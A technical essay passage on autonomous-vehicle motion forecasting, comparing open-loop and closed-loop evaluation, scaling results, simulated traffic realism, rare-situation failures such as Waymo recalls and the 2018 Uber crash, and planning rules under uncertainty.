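| PDM-Closed (formula plus constant-speed forecasts) | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| The human driver's recorded path | 100 | 94 | 80 |

PDM-Open is a small network that receives only the ego car's recent motion and the centre line of its route. It had the best open-loop score of any planner tested, much as a camera-free network matched UniAD on nuScenes, but when it drove the car, its small errors built up until the car left the road. IDM sometimes chose a different lane from the human driver, which ruined its open-loop score but did not harm its driving. Even the human driver's recorded path lost points when the other vehicles reacted, because a fixed path can't respond to traffic that behaves differently from the recording.

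PDM-Closed tries 15 paths, combining five speeds with three positions in the lane. It simulates each for 4 s against forecasts in which every other agent keeps its speed, then picks the best. Without those forecasts, its reactive score fell from 92 to 86. Forecasting the other agents helped, but a method as crude as assuming constant speed was enough to reach 92.

In another experiment, researchers trained a network to correct PDM-Closed's path towards the human driver's. When it corrected the whole path, the open-loop score rose to 87 and the reactive closed-loop score fell to 58. When it corrected only the part beyond 2 s, the open-loop score was 84 and the reactive closed-loop score was 92. The simulator's controller uses only the first 2 s of a plan, so this later correction doubled the open-loop score without changing how the car drove.

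*Towards learning-based planning* (2024), the paper that describes the nuPlan benchmark, warns that IDM may have an unfair advantage when the simulated traffic also follows IDM. But IDM scored almost the same when the other vehicles repeated their recorded paths, so this can't explain much of its lead. Dauner and colleagues also admit that replayed vehicles seem too aggressive because they ignore the ego car, that IDM vehicles are unrealistically passive, and that PDM-Closed never changes lanes.

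### Better forecasts for the same planner

Tran and colleagues tested learned forecasters only in artificial traffic, and Dauner and colleagues gave their planner only constant-speed forecasts. In *Closing the Loop*, Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) trained forecasters on four other datasets and tested them in recorded traffic on nuPlan. They picked 50 scenes in which the ego car and another road user would have reached the same place within 3 s of each other. They used two planners, one that considered only the most probable future of each agent and one that kept separate plans for different futures and delayed choosing between them. They also tested smaller versions of each network and used the true futures as a perfect forecaster.

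| Forecaster | Parameters | minADE while driving | Driving score, one future | Driving score, several futures | Collisions, several futures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True futures | – | 0 | 0.746 | 0.881 | 2% |
| Wayformer | 15.2 million | 0.87 m | 0.654 | 0.837 | 6% |
| Wayformer-Mini | 3.9 million | 0.88 m | 0.693 | 0.836 | 4% |
| MTR | 65.2 million | 0.94 m | 0.697 | 0.818 | 8% |
| MTR-Mini | 9.3 million | 0.98 m | 0.697 | 0.850 | 2% |
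| AutoBot | 1.5 million | 1.07 m | 0.585 | 0.790 | 8% |
| Simple extrapolation | – | 1.52 m (six guesses) | 0.697 | 0.748 | 4% |

MTR-Mini has 86% fewer parameters than MTR and slightly larger forecast errors, but the driving was at least as good with it. The planner that uses several predicted futures drove about equally well with average errors up to about 1.3 m, but it did much worse with simple extrapolation than with the best networks. The planner that uses one predicted future drove no better with learned forecasts than with extrapolation. It did worst with AutoBot, whose forecasts changed abruptly from one moment to the next. Tran and colleagues found only a weak link between such changes and driving quality, so this effect may depend on the planner.

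Bouzidi and colleagues note that only 8 cm of forecast error separates the top 20 entries on Waymo's leaderboard. Differences that small probably have no visible effect on driving in a test like theirs. The evidence that smaller networks drive better is weaker. MTR's 8% collision rate represents four collisions, and MTR-Mini's 2% represents one. If the two were equally safe, five collisions would still split at least that unevenly more than a third of the time. The other road users also repeated their recorded paths, so the test doesn't show how they would react to the autonomous vehicle.

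### Waymo's scaling study

In June 2025, Baniodeh and colleagues at Waymo reported that forecasting and driving improved together. They trained 84 versions of their joint forecaster, with between 0.9 million and 118 million parameters, on up to 447,000 hours of human driving. The recordings cover 5.6 million miles and yield 541 million training examples. The team used seven amounts of training compute, the largest more than 100 times the smallest.

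A fixed budget can pay for a large model that sees few examples or a small one that sees many. To find the best balance, the researchers modelled the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next movement, as

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of examples, and E the part that no amount of scaling removes. In their experiments, the best N grew as the budget to the power 0.63 and the best D as the budget to the power 0.44. With ten times the computing power, the best model is therefore about 4.3 times larger and trains on about 2.8 times as many examples. At the same budget, the best language model is roughly 50 times larger. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that driving calls for less stored knowledge than language does, and that most recordings show ordinary driving, so a model needs many of them to learn less common behaviour.

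The loss fell steadily as training compute grew, but the curve began to flatten, and a formula with a floor on the loss fitted better than one without. If the floor reflects how unpredictable people are, more training can't lower it. Baniodeh and colleagues think it more likely comes from too little data, overlapping examples and a basic set of inputs, which better data could fix.

Average distance error fell along with the loss. A trained model's forecasts can also improve if it samples more futures. With the samples grouped into six forecasts, raising their number from 8 to 1,024 per scene improved every score, with diminishing returns. Up to a point, a small model with many samples could match a larger one with few. Beyond that point, the larger model was the better use of the same computing power.

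For the closed-loop test, Baniodeh and colleagues trained each model briefly to plan for the ego car along a given route, and then let it drive in simulated scenarios of 30 s. Every 0.1 s the model sampled 128 paths. The car followed the start of the path yᵢ that minimized

(1/128) Σⱼ ADE(yᵢ, yⱼ) − α [progress(yᵢ) − average progress]

The first term favours the most typical path, and the second rewards getting further along the route. The researchers set α separately for each model so that all of them drove about equally assertively. A scenario counted as a failure if the ego car collided, or travelled much more or much less far than the human driver had. Failures fell as the training budget grew, much as the loss did.

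### Were the earlier studies comparing unlike models?

Baniodeh and colleagues explain the conflict by noting that earlier studies compared systems with different designs, sizes and training objectives, any of which could weaken the agreement between the two kinds of test. Their own study varied only scale. Work by Roelofs and colleagues gives this explanation some independent support. The most accurate forecaster wasn't always the most robust when they compared different architectures, but accuracy and robustness rose together when they trained one architecture on increasing amounts of data.

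But the two scores can also disagree across versions of a single design. When Dauner and colleagues cut IDM's maximum acceleration from 1.0 to 0.1 m/s², its open-loop score rose from 38 to 48 and its reactive closed-loop score fell from 77 to 54. In a version of PDM-Open without the centre line, adding the ego car's past motion to its current state raised the open-loop score from 69 to 72 and lowered the closed-loop score from 51 to 38. MTR is a larger version of MTR-Mini, and it was more accurate but drove no better. The effect of size on driving may be too small to see in 50 scenes, but an effect that small would be a weak reason to pick one forecaster over another.

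Unlike models can agree as well, if the open-loop test measures the right things. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* compares published results for end-to-end systems on NAVSIM, which replays recorded traffic, and on the closed-loop Bench2Drive. Instead of distance from the human path, NAVSIM's score uses

no collision × stays on road × (5 · time margin + 2 · comfort + 5 · progress) / 12

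Across eight systems with different designs, this score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the driving score. Across seven systems, distance from the human path had a reported correlation of −0.36 with the driving score, which is not statistically significant. The correlation calculated from the ranks in the paper's table is weaker, at −0.14.

This comparison covers only eight systems, and the driving score can vary by about 5 points between runs of the same system. SafeDrive's results differed most between NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. It had the best scores for avoiding collisions and staying on the road, but it ranked third on NAVSIM and fifth in driving, because Bench2Drive penalizes cars that drive too slowly. Of the parts of NAVSIM's score, progress predicted driving best (0.83). Collision avoidance predicted it much less well (0.45), partly because nearly all the systems avoided collisions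 almost every time. Waymo's adjustment for assertiveness removes this difference between cautious and bold systems, which probably made its two kinds of score agree more closely.

Waymo's definition of failure also strengthens the link between open-loop error and failures. Two of the three kinds of failure are departures from what the human driver did. Because the models learned to imitate human drivers, a better imitator will tend to fail less even if it is no safer, and a total for all three kinds doesn't show how much collisions fell. The simulated traffic mixed replayed agents with agents that had also learned by imitation. Baniodeh and colleagues caution that their range of budgets is too narrow to establish a law for driving quality. The study is good evidence that a company scaling up one design can use open-loop error to track its progress. It provides little evidence about whether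 an outsider can use a leaderboard to tell which of two designs drives better.

### How realistic is the simulated traffic?

Closed-loop results depend on how the simulated drivers behave. If the creeping driver in a simulation always yields, a forecaster that always predicts "waits" will look excellent. The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge tests simulated road users for realism. According to *TerraZero* (2026), an entry receives 1.1 s of a recorded scene and simulates the next 8 s 32 times, for up to 128 agents. The agents respond to one another's simulated movements.

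The score measures how probable the recorded behaviour is under those 32 versions. If the creeping car is moving at about its recorded speed in 8 of them at a given moment, that speed gets a probability of roughly a quarter. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) lists nine such measures, grouped into motion, interaction and the map, with extra weight on collisions. The 2025 edition added traffic-light violations.

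*Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) reports a realism score of 0.7855 for SMART-R1 on the 2025 test and 0.7145 for its own model, which lets the user control how the agents behave. Most of the leading models either learn in closed loop or predict motion tokens, as MotionLM does. *RLFTSim* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train simulated drivers on the realism score itself. This will raise the score but make it a weaker check on realism, because a model can improve on the nine or ten things the score measures without becoming more realistic in other ways.

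In the challenge, too, a closer match to recordings has come with worse driving. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) compares driving models trained by imitation with models trained by self-play, in which they practise among copies of themselves. Pure self-play scored 0.68 for realism, and self-play with a small amount of human data scored 0.725. A model that imitated 52 days of human driving scored highest, at 0.755, but it collided more often and completed fewer of its tasks.

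Researchers often avoid reactive traffic in tests for this reason. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) trains forecasters among reactive agents but tests them against replayed traffic, because otherwise the results would also depend on the simulated drivers. *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026) also uses replayed traffic to test a forecaster that steers the ego car, and varies how often the car replans. These tests catch errors that build up over time, but not errors in predicting how people respond to the ego car.

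Closed-loop tests don't always show which system drives better either. *WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark for highway work zones, tested two end-to-end planners in simulation and found their driving too close to rank. The test did show a trade-off between progress and safety, which can't be seen by replaying recordings because the recorded path determines how far the car gets.

### An experiment that could decide it

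The most direct test would keep the planner, the scenes and the computing resources fixed and change only the forecaster. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) defines a good forecaster as the one that produces the best driving with a given planner, then looks for a score that takes less computation and ranks forecasters in the same order. *From Learned-Mode AV-Traffic Pairing to Planner Decisions* (2026) takes the same approach to a narrower question. It removes only the learned pairing between the ego car's futures and those of the traffic, leaving each agent's separate forecast unchanged, so any change in the plan must come from the pairing.

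A full test would need several designs, each in several sizes. Waymo's explanation would hold if driving improved with size within each design, but designs with equal forecast error drove differently. It would fail if larger versions were more accurate but drove no better, as with MTR. The test should use equally assertive planners, as Waymo's study did, and count collisions separately from departures from human driving. Researchers should also repeat it with replayed traffic and with several kinds of reactive traffic, since a ranking that changes with the simulated drivers can't be trusted on the road. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* likewise advises using at least one test on real recordings and one with reactive traffic.

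The main obstacle is the number of scenes needed. Reliably telling a 2% collision rate from an 8% one takes about 200 scenes per forecaster, and telling 2% from 3% takes about 3,800. Academic groups can run tests of that size with simple simulated traffic, but the companies have the most realistic simulators and the largest collections of difficult scenes. An operator could also compare two forecasters on the road by assigning them to its cars at random and counting hard braking and near misses, which are much more common than crashes. This would remove the doubt about simulated drivers, because real people would be reacting to the cars.

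## Can forecasters learn to handle rare situations?

Fleets record enough hard braking to compare two forecasters on it, but many of the situations that are hardest to forecast occur too rarely for such a comparison. Researchers call these situations the long tail because there are many kinds and each is rare.

A situation can be rare because it involves an unusual object, such as a car towing a boat, and the forecaster must have learned how that object moves. It can also be rare because an ordinary road user does something unusual, such as pulling out of a driveway, stopping, and reversing back in. Often nothing in the road user's earlier movement reveals this, so the forecaster can at best give it a small, accurate probability. Or the place may be unfamiliar, and the forecaster has to apply what it learned about lanes to a road shape that never appeared in training.

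### What an average hides

*SAIL* (Rao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) presents a forecaster trained specifically for rare cases and reports its errors on the hardest ones separately. On nuScenes, with a 2 s horizon and 25 guesses per agent, its minFDE (the final-position error of the best guess) was 0.98 m for the hardest 5% of cases and 0.19 m for the rest. The weighted average is 0.23 m, which is close to the error in easy cases. For the hardest 1%, the error was 1.58 m, nearly 29% lower than the best earlier forecaster's 2.22 m, but this improvement changes the overall average by only 6 mm.

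The measured size of the problem depends on how researchers choose the hard cases. *On Exposing the Challenging Long Tail in Future Prediction of Traffic Actors* (Makansi, Çiçek and colleagues, 2021) ranked cases by the error of a Kalman filter, a standard method that smooths a track and extends it. Rao and colleagues ranked them by the error of a baseline forecaster. The same version of Trajectron++ had a final error of 1.02 m on the hardest 1% under the first ranking and 4.43 m under the second. Ranking by a forecaster's own errors also picks out cases where it happened to do badly, so other forecasters will tend to look better on them.

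The most dangerous cases aren't always the hardest to forecast. Rao and colleagues also ranked cases by the inverse of the time to collision, which is the time until two road users would meet if neither changed speed. Over 2 s, SAIL's final error was 0.40 m for the riskiest 1% of cases and 0.48 m for the riskiest 2%. Rao and colleagues suggest that many of the riskiest cases are cars following each other closely at a steady speed. Sudden changes are harder to forecast. Over 6 s, the final error was 0.78 m for normal driving, 1.01 m for abrupt acceleration and 1.41 m for abrupt lane changes.

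### Why the data run short

If an event occurs once in *m* miles, a dataset of M miles contains M/m examples on average, and the chance that it contains none is e^(−M/m). The table compares the 5.6 million miles of human driving in Waymo's scaling study with the 200 million driverless miles Waymo had reached by August 2026.

| How often the event occurs | Expected examples in 5.6 million miles | Chance of none | Expected examples in 200 million miles | Chance of none |
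|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 1 million miles | 5.6 | 0.4% | 200 | about 0 |
| Once in 10 million miles | 0.56 | 57% | 20 | about 0 |
| Once in 100 million miles | 0.056 | 95% | 2 | 14% |
| Once in 1 billion miles | 0.0056 | 99% | 0.2 | 82% |

Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of rare situation, each occurring once in 10 million miles. A car then meets one of them every 10,000 miles. About 57% of the kinds would be missing from 5.6 million miles of training data, so the car would meet a missing kind about every 17,500 miles. In October 2025, NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week. At that pace, the fleet would meet a missing kind about 114 times a week.

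A dataset of 200 million miles would include nearly all of these kinds of rare situations. But if there are instead 100,000 kinds that each occur once in a billion miles, a car still meets one every 10,000 miles on average, and 82% of the kinds are missing even from the 200-million-mile dataset. Much of the disagreement about whether more data will solve the problem is about which of these cases is closer to real traffic, and nobody has measured that well.

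Rare situations matter more as ordinary driving gets safer. In Bloomberg Law's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025), Waymo says its cars have injury crashes involving pedestrians at one-twelfth the rate of human drivers. Over a distance in which human drivers have 12 such crashes, Waymo's cars would have one. A rare failure that added one crash over that distance would raise the human total by 8% but double Waymo's. Waymo's low overall rate mostly reflects ordinary traffic, which supplies nearly all the miles, so it is weak evidence about how the cars handle any particular rare situation.

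### A truck towed at an angle

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle. The tow truck was driving straight ahead in a shared center turn lane, and the pickup stuck out into the travel lane to the right. A driverless Waymo car came up behind in that travel lane and hit the pickup with its front left side. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later another Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both impacts were at low relative speed, and nobody was hurt.

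Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) explains that a towed pickup's rearmost axle was steered to one side, so the pickup never lined up behind the tow truck. The software could therefore forecast the pickup's motion incorrectly.

The company did not publish the forecast. One plausible explanation is that the forecaster relied on the direction the pickup was facing, which is a good guide to where nearly every other vehicle will go. If a vehicle moves at 10 m/s but points 20° away from its line of travel, a forecast along its heading will be almost 7 m too far to one side after 2 s, enough to make the lane look clear. Extending the pickup's actual motion would have worked, because although a vehicle towed at an angle is rare, the pickup was moving in an ordinary way behind the tow truck.

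Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) reports that the company's cars had driven more than 10 million driverless miles by February 2024. Both crashes came from a single encounter in roughly that distance. Human drivers meeting the pickup would probably have reacted differently from one another, but the two Waymo cars ran the same software and made the same mistake. Waymo updated the 444 affected cars between 20 December and 12 January.

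### A pedestrian the software kept reclassifying

More recordings would not have prevented the crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. At about 10 p.m., a Volvo that Uber was testing in autonomous mode, with a human operator on board, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk.

Uber's software classed each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". It treated "other" objects as stationary and forecast the movement of the rest from their past positions and the usual goal of their class. Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using its past positions. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates serious transport accidents, reconstructed what happened.

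| Time before impact | Class | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | Other | Stays where it is |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stays where it is |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Continues along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between staying put and continuing along that lane |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stays where it is |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Continues along the lane next to the car's |
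| 1.5 s | Other | Stays where it is, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | Moves into the car's lane |

The car was travelling at 44 mph (about 20 m/s). Uber capped its automatic braking at 7 m/s² and the rate at which braking could increase at 5 m/s³. Under those limits, the car needed about 41 m to stop, a distance it covered in 2.1 s at that speed. It had detected the woman 5.6 s before impact, so a correct forecast at any time in the next 3.5 s would have let it stop. Two positions a second apart would have been enough to show that something was crossing the road.

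By the time the software forecast a collision, it was too late to stop. Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking because it was worried about false alarms. The operator was looking down until about a second before impact.

Uber's fleet had driven this test route about 50,000 times, but its engineers had not designed the software to account for people crossing outside crosswalks. Jaywalking is common, so the case was rare only in the sense that the software's design left it out. A neural forecaster can also miss such a case if the tracking software starts a new track each time it reclassifies an object, losing the object's earlier motion. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber later changed its path prediction to take tracking history into account.

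### When a fix does not hold

Engineers can correct a failure once they know about it, but a software change can also create a new one. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), some of its cars stopped for school buses with flashing red lights and then drove on too early. This happened only after an August 2025 release changed how the software predicts what other road users intend. The change caused the software in some cars to determine that the car was blocking the bus and should move out of its way.

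Waymo finished updating all 3,067 cars on 17 November 2025. Nearly a year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the reported incidents occurred after the update (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). The NTSB is separately investigating incidents in Austin, including two in January 2026.

Waymo had similar trouble with closed freeway lanes. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six cases in April 2026 in which cars drove past closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. The company restricted freeway driving until it introduced countermeasures, but on 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. These failures mostly concern road rules and closures, and only the school-bus fault began with a change in forecasting,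 but they show that fixing the known examples of a failure may leave others.

### Giving rare cases more weight

The most direct remedy is to make rare cases count for more in training. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 training examples are hard. Engineers must count each hard example 99 times to give the hard and ordinary examples equal influence. The network may then memorize the details of those 1,000 examples, and ordinary traffic has less influence on its training. Showing the network the hard examples more often has much the same effect.

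Makansi and colleagues compared these methods with one of their own. A network turns each scene into a list of numbers, and they found that it gave hard scenes nearly the same numbers as easy ones that looked similar. A creeping car that is about to shoot forward, for example, would end up among the many that wait. They therefore added a term to the training loss. If zᵢ and zⱼ are the lists for two scenes of similar difficulty, the term is

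−log [exp(zᵢ · zⱼ / τ) / Σₖ exp(zᵢ · zₖ / τ)]

where the sum runs over the other scenes in the training batch and τ sets how sharply the term separates them. The term is small when scenes of similar difficulty have similar lists and the others do not. This is called contrastive training, and it lets hard scenes share what the network learns about them. The table shows minFDE in metres.

| Training | Pedestrians, all cases | Pedestrians, hardest 1% | nuScenes, all cases | nuScenes, hardest 1% |
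|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.32 | 0.87 | 0.32 | 1.02 |
| Hard cases shown more often | 0.53 | 1.22 | 0.37 | 1.33 |
| Hard cases weighted more | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 1.67 |
| Contrastive | 0.32 | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.85 |

On nuScenes, giving hard cases extra weight in training made the forecasts worse even for those cases. In another test, where the task was to forecast vehicles' positions in the camera image, extra weight reduced the error on the hardest 1% of cases by 55% but doubled the average error. Contrastive training reduced the error on those cases by only 24% but left the average unchanged, so the better choice there depends on how much accuracy in ordinary traffic an engineer will give up.

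Contrastive training can't supply information missing from the scene. Makansi and colleagues found that their method still failed when a pedestrian suddenly turned back.

SAIL builds on this method by also accounting for collision risk and the complexity of the movement, and by regrouping the cases during training. On the hardest 1% of cases, its final error was 28.8% lower than that of the best earlier forecaster, but its average error along the path was only 3.8% lower. On the easiest 95%, its average error was 14% higher than that of the best competitor, a difference of only 2 cm. SAIL also makes 25 guesses per agent, while many industrial planners receive only three, so the improvement would probably be smaller for these planners.

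### Generated scenes

Engineers can also create the situations that their recordings lack. Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere*, did this for unfamiliar road shapes. They took scenes from an earlier Argoverse dataset, recorded in parts of Pittsburgh and Miami, and bent the road ahead into a single turn, a double turn or a series of ripples. They also slowed each vehicle to a speed at which it could take the sharpest bend:

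v_max = √(μgR)

Here μ is the coefficient of friction between tyres and road, which they set at 0.7, g is gravitational acceleration and R is the radius of the bend. A vehicle at 15 m/s, for example, needs a radius of at least 33 m. For each scene, they searched for the altered version that sent the most forecast positions off the road. The table shows the share of scenes in which at least one forecast position was off the road.

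| Forecaster | Original scenes | Altered scenes |
|---|---|---|
| DATF | 2% | 82% |
| LaneGCN | 1% | 66% |
| WIMP | 1% | 63% |
| Rule that follows the lane centre | 0% | 0% |

The altered scenes were drivable, since the simple rule's predictions never left the road. The neural forecasters seem to have learned the road shapes of two cities better than they learned to follow lanes in general. Bahari and colleagues then searched maps of New York, Paris, Hong Kong and New Mexico for similar roads, and found real places where the forecasters failed. The forecasters would fail less often in a new city than the percentages suggest, because the researchers looked for the worst version of every scene.

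Further training LaneGCN on a mix of original and altered scenes reduced its failure rate by 30% without making it less accurate on the original data. If that reduction applies to the 66% in the table, LaneGCN would still fail on about 46% of the altered scenes. The lane-following rule does better here because its designers built in the assumption that vehicles follow their lanes, which is right for these scenes but would be wrong for a pickup straddling two lanes.

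A forecaster trained on generated scenes learns only from situations their makers thought to include, and training on bent roads doesn't prepare it for a towed truck. Unusual behaviour is harder to generate than unusual roads, because an invented driver may not act as a real one would. Makansi and colleagues observe that even the most realistic simulations differ from real traffic. Rao and colleagues cite newer systems that create traffic scenarios with image-generation methods or language models. These systems produce a wider range of scenarios, but the drivers in them may still behave unrealistically. Still, the datasets that Makansi and colleagues reviewed contain no fatal collisions, so generated scenes may be the only source of the worst cases.

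### New places and larger models

Testing a forecaster on a different dataset shows how well it handles real places it has not seen. Wang and colleagues conclude from their review that most methods lose a good deal of accuracy outside their own data. However, when Makansi and colleagues trained a forecaster on camera recordings from nuScenes and ran it on Waymo recordings without retraining, its error was lower on Waymo. Its average error was 7.1 on nuScenes and 6.4 on Waymo, and its error on the hardest 1% was 36.2 and 27.3. The Waymo recordings may have been easier. Nobody trained the same network on Waymo data for comparison, so the result doesn't show how much accuracy the forecaster lost by switching datasets.

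Companies with large fleets can search their recordings for a particular situation, such as towed vehicles, and add what they find to the training data. Wang and colleagues describe a cycle in which the car also flags scenes that look unfamiliar, which engineers then label and use to retrain the forecaster. Retraining helps only with situations that have already happened. The first car to meet a new one is unprepared, and so is a second car that arrives a few minutes later, as happened in Phoenix.

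A larger model trained on general text and images might recognize things that test cars have never encountered, because photographs of trucks towed backwards, flooded streets and people pushing bicycles across roads are easy to find on the internet. For this reason, Waymo uses a slower, Gemini-trained model for unusual scenes, and NVIDIA uses a model that generates explanations for its decisions.

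A model that can describe a towed pickup in words still has to predict correctly where it will be in 2 s, and quickly enough for the car to act. The published results for EMMA, Waymo's experimental driving model, are mostly averages over many scenes, which an improvement on the rarest 1% would barely change. Waymo's cars drove into construction zones in 2026, after the company had described its slower model. These incidents don't show what the model contributed, but having it was not enough to prevent them.

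### Recognizing an unfamiliar scene

A car may be able to detect situations it can't forecast and slow down. Wang and colleagues recommend that systems detect when conditions differ from those in training, assess how serious the difference is, and switch to a fallback if necessary.

One common method is to train several networks on the same data from different starting points. They usually agree about familiar scenes, where the data determined the answer, and tend to disagree elsewhere. If five networks place a car with a boat trailer 2, 5, 6, 9 and 12 m ahead after 2 s, the planner should not rely on any of these predictions. But the networks can share a mistake. If all five have learned that vehicles go where they point, they will agree on the wrong path for the towed pickup.

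The forecaster's recent errors are another signal. If the pickup kept deviating from its forecast path, the car could have noticed within a second or two by comparing old forecasts with new positions. This wouldn't help with a driver who behaves normally until the last moment.

False alarms limit how strongly the car can respond. Suppose a car meets an unfamiliar scene once in 10,000 miles, and its detector catches every one but also raises a false alarm once in 100 miles. Only about 1 alarm in 100 is real. Easing off once every 100 miles would be a small nuisance, but braking hard that often would endanger the drivers behind. Uber added a one-second delay before emergency braking to address this problem, but the delay used up most of the time left to brake.

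Waymo's recent remedies rely partly on this kind of caution. One update slows the car when its software detects a possible construction zone, though some of the original failures happened because the software did not recognize the zone. After problems with flooded roads, Waymo's interim remedy was to tighten weather limits on where and when its cars operate and to update their maps, according to NHTSA. Such limits do not require the car to detect the hazard, but they work only for hazards that the company can foresee.

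### Testing on situations left out of training

Researchers could test whether forecasters learn something general about rare situations by removing one kind from the training data. For example, they could delete every recording of a towed vehicle, train a forecaster, and compare its errors on towed vehicles with those of a forecaster trained on the full data. They could then repeat the test with more data of other kinds, with generated scenes, and with larger models. If errors on the missing kind fell as the model grew, it would be reasonable to expect progress on situations that nobody has recorded. If they fell only when the training data included that kind, each kind of rare situation would need its own examples, and the difficulty of collecting them would limit what forecasters can learn.

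The same design also works for places. One forecaster could be trained on five of the six Waymo cities and a copy on all six, then both could be tested on the city left out of the first one's training. This would provide the comparison missing from the nuScenes transfer test.

Operators can test a repair by counting the miles driven since without a failure. If a failure used to occur once in *m* miles, 3*m* miles without one show, with 95% confidence, that the rate has fallen. Waymo knew of 12 citations for passing school buses between 25 September and 14 November 2025. At two million miles a week, that is about one in 1.2 million miles. Another 3.6 million miles without a citation would therefore have been good evidence that the repair worked. The fleet drove that far in less than two weeks, although the count should include only days when schools were open.

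For a failure like the towed pickup, which occurred once in roughly 10 million miles, the same check takes 30 million miles. That is about three times the total distance Waymo's driverless cars had driven by early 2024. For an event that occurs once in a billion miles, the check takes three billion miles, so engineers would have to rely on simulation and on tests using whole categories left out of training.

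## How much caution and computing time can the car afford?

The ego car often has less than a second to use a forecast. In the driveway scene, it is travelling at 15 m/s and is 30 m from the driveway. If it can brake at 6 m/s², it needs 15²/(2 · 6) = 18.75 m to stop. That leaves 11.25 m, which it covers in 0.75 s at its current speed. If it holds that speed and watches the creeping car for any longer, it can no longer stop before the driveway.

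Computing time takes up part of the same 0.75 s. If the forecaster takes 0.25 s, the last forecast that can still trigger a stop uses sensor data from 0.5 s into the scene. Starting a new forecast every 0.1 s, before the previous one has finished, doesn't shorten this delay, because each forecast still arrives 0.25 s after its data.

The lost quarter of a second can matter a great deal, as a simple calculation shows. *RACP* (2024) describes a planner that updates its belief about another driver's intention with Bayes' rule:

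new belief in future *j* ∝ old belief in *j* × probability density of the observed position under *j*

Suppose the forecaster starts with a 20% chance that the creeping car pulls out, accelerating at 2 m/s², and an 80% chance that it slows to a stop at 0.5 m/s². After *t* seconds, the car's positions in the two cases are 1.25*t*² m apart. Suppose the tracker measures position with a standard deviation of 0.2 m, and the car is actually pulling out. The table shows the probabilities the planner would assign to the two cases, given one typical measurement, at the last moment when the autonomous vehicle can still stop.

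| Ego car's behaviour | Forecaster's computing time | Time spent watching | Distance between the futures | Belief in "pulls out" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds its speed | 0.25 s | 0.50 s | 0.31 m | 46% |
| Holds its speed | none | 0.75 s | 0.70 m | 99% |
| Eases off at 1.5 m/s² | 0.25 s | 0.81 s | 0.81 m | 99.9% |

Easing off postpones the last moment for braking from 0.75 s to 1.06 s because a slower car needs less room to stop. A real tracker combines many measurements, so it would distinguish the futures sooner. But the distance between the futures would still grow with the square of the time, so most of the evidence would come in the last few tenths of a second.

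### Four rules for acting on several futures

A planner also needs a rule for choosing a path when the evidence is incomplete. Let c(i, j) be the cost of plan *i* if future *j* happens, and pⱼ the probability of that future. Four rules are common:

- Lowest expected cost: choose the plan with the smallest Σⱼ pⱼ c(i, j).
- A cap on collision probability: choose the quickest plan whose collision probability is no higher than a limit δ.
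- Worst case: choose the plan with the smallest maxⱼ c(i, j), whatever the probabilities.
- Branching, also called contingency planning: choose one opening segment, *a*, and a separate continuation, bⱼ, for each future, with the smallest c(a) + Σⱼ pⱼ c(a, bⱼ). The opening must leave a safe continuation in every future.

Suppose that under the first three rules, the car must choose now between driving on at 15 m/s and stopping before the driveway. Driving on causes a crash if the other driver pulls out. Stopping at 3.75 m/s² and then accelerating at 2 m/s² back to 15 m/s delays the car by 5.75 s. The table uses a cap of 5% and the earlier assumption that a crash is 500 times as bad as braking.

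| Rule | 20% chance of pulling out | 3% chance | 0.1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected cost | Stop | Stop | Drive on |
| Cap of 5% | Stop | Drive on | Drive on |
| Worst case | Stop | Stop | Stop |
| Branching | Ease off, then decide | Ease off or hold speed, then decide | Hold speed, then decide |

The expected-cost rule depends on how heavily it weights a crash relative to a stop. A ratio of 500 makes a crash as bad as 500 stops, or about 48 minutes of delay, and few people would accept that equivalence. A realistic ratio would be much higher, so the planner would brake at crash probabilities well below the present threshold of 0.2% and would need to estimate them accurately.

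A cap on risk treats all plans below the limit as equally acceptable. With a 3% chance of collision at every driveway, a car that never revised its plan would crash at about 3 driveways in every 100. *RACP* sets its limit at 0.05, but applies it to the collision probability multiplied by severity, which is the ego car's share of the two vehicles' combined mass times their relative speed. For two cars of equal mass and a relative speed of 15 m/s, the severity is 7.5, so the formula taken literally allows a collision probability of only about 0.7%. *RACP* also applies the limit to the highest risk at any single moment, so a plan with a risk of 0.04 at several moments would pass.

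Under the worst-case rule, the ego car stops whenever "pulls out" is on the forecaster's list. If the chance of pulling out is 0.1%, the rule adds about 1.6 hours of delay for each crash it prevents. If the chance is one in a million, it adds about 1,600 hours.

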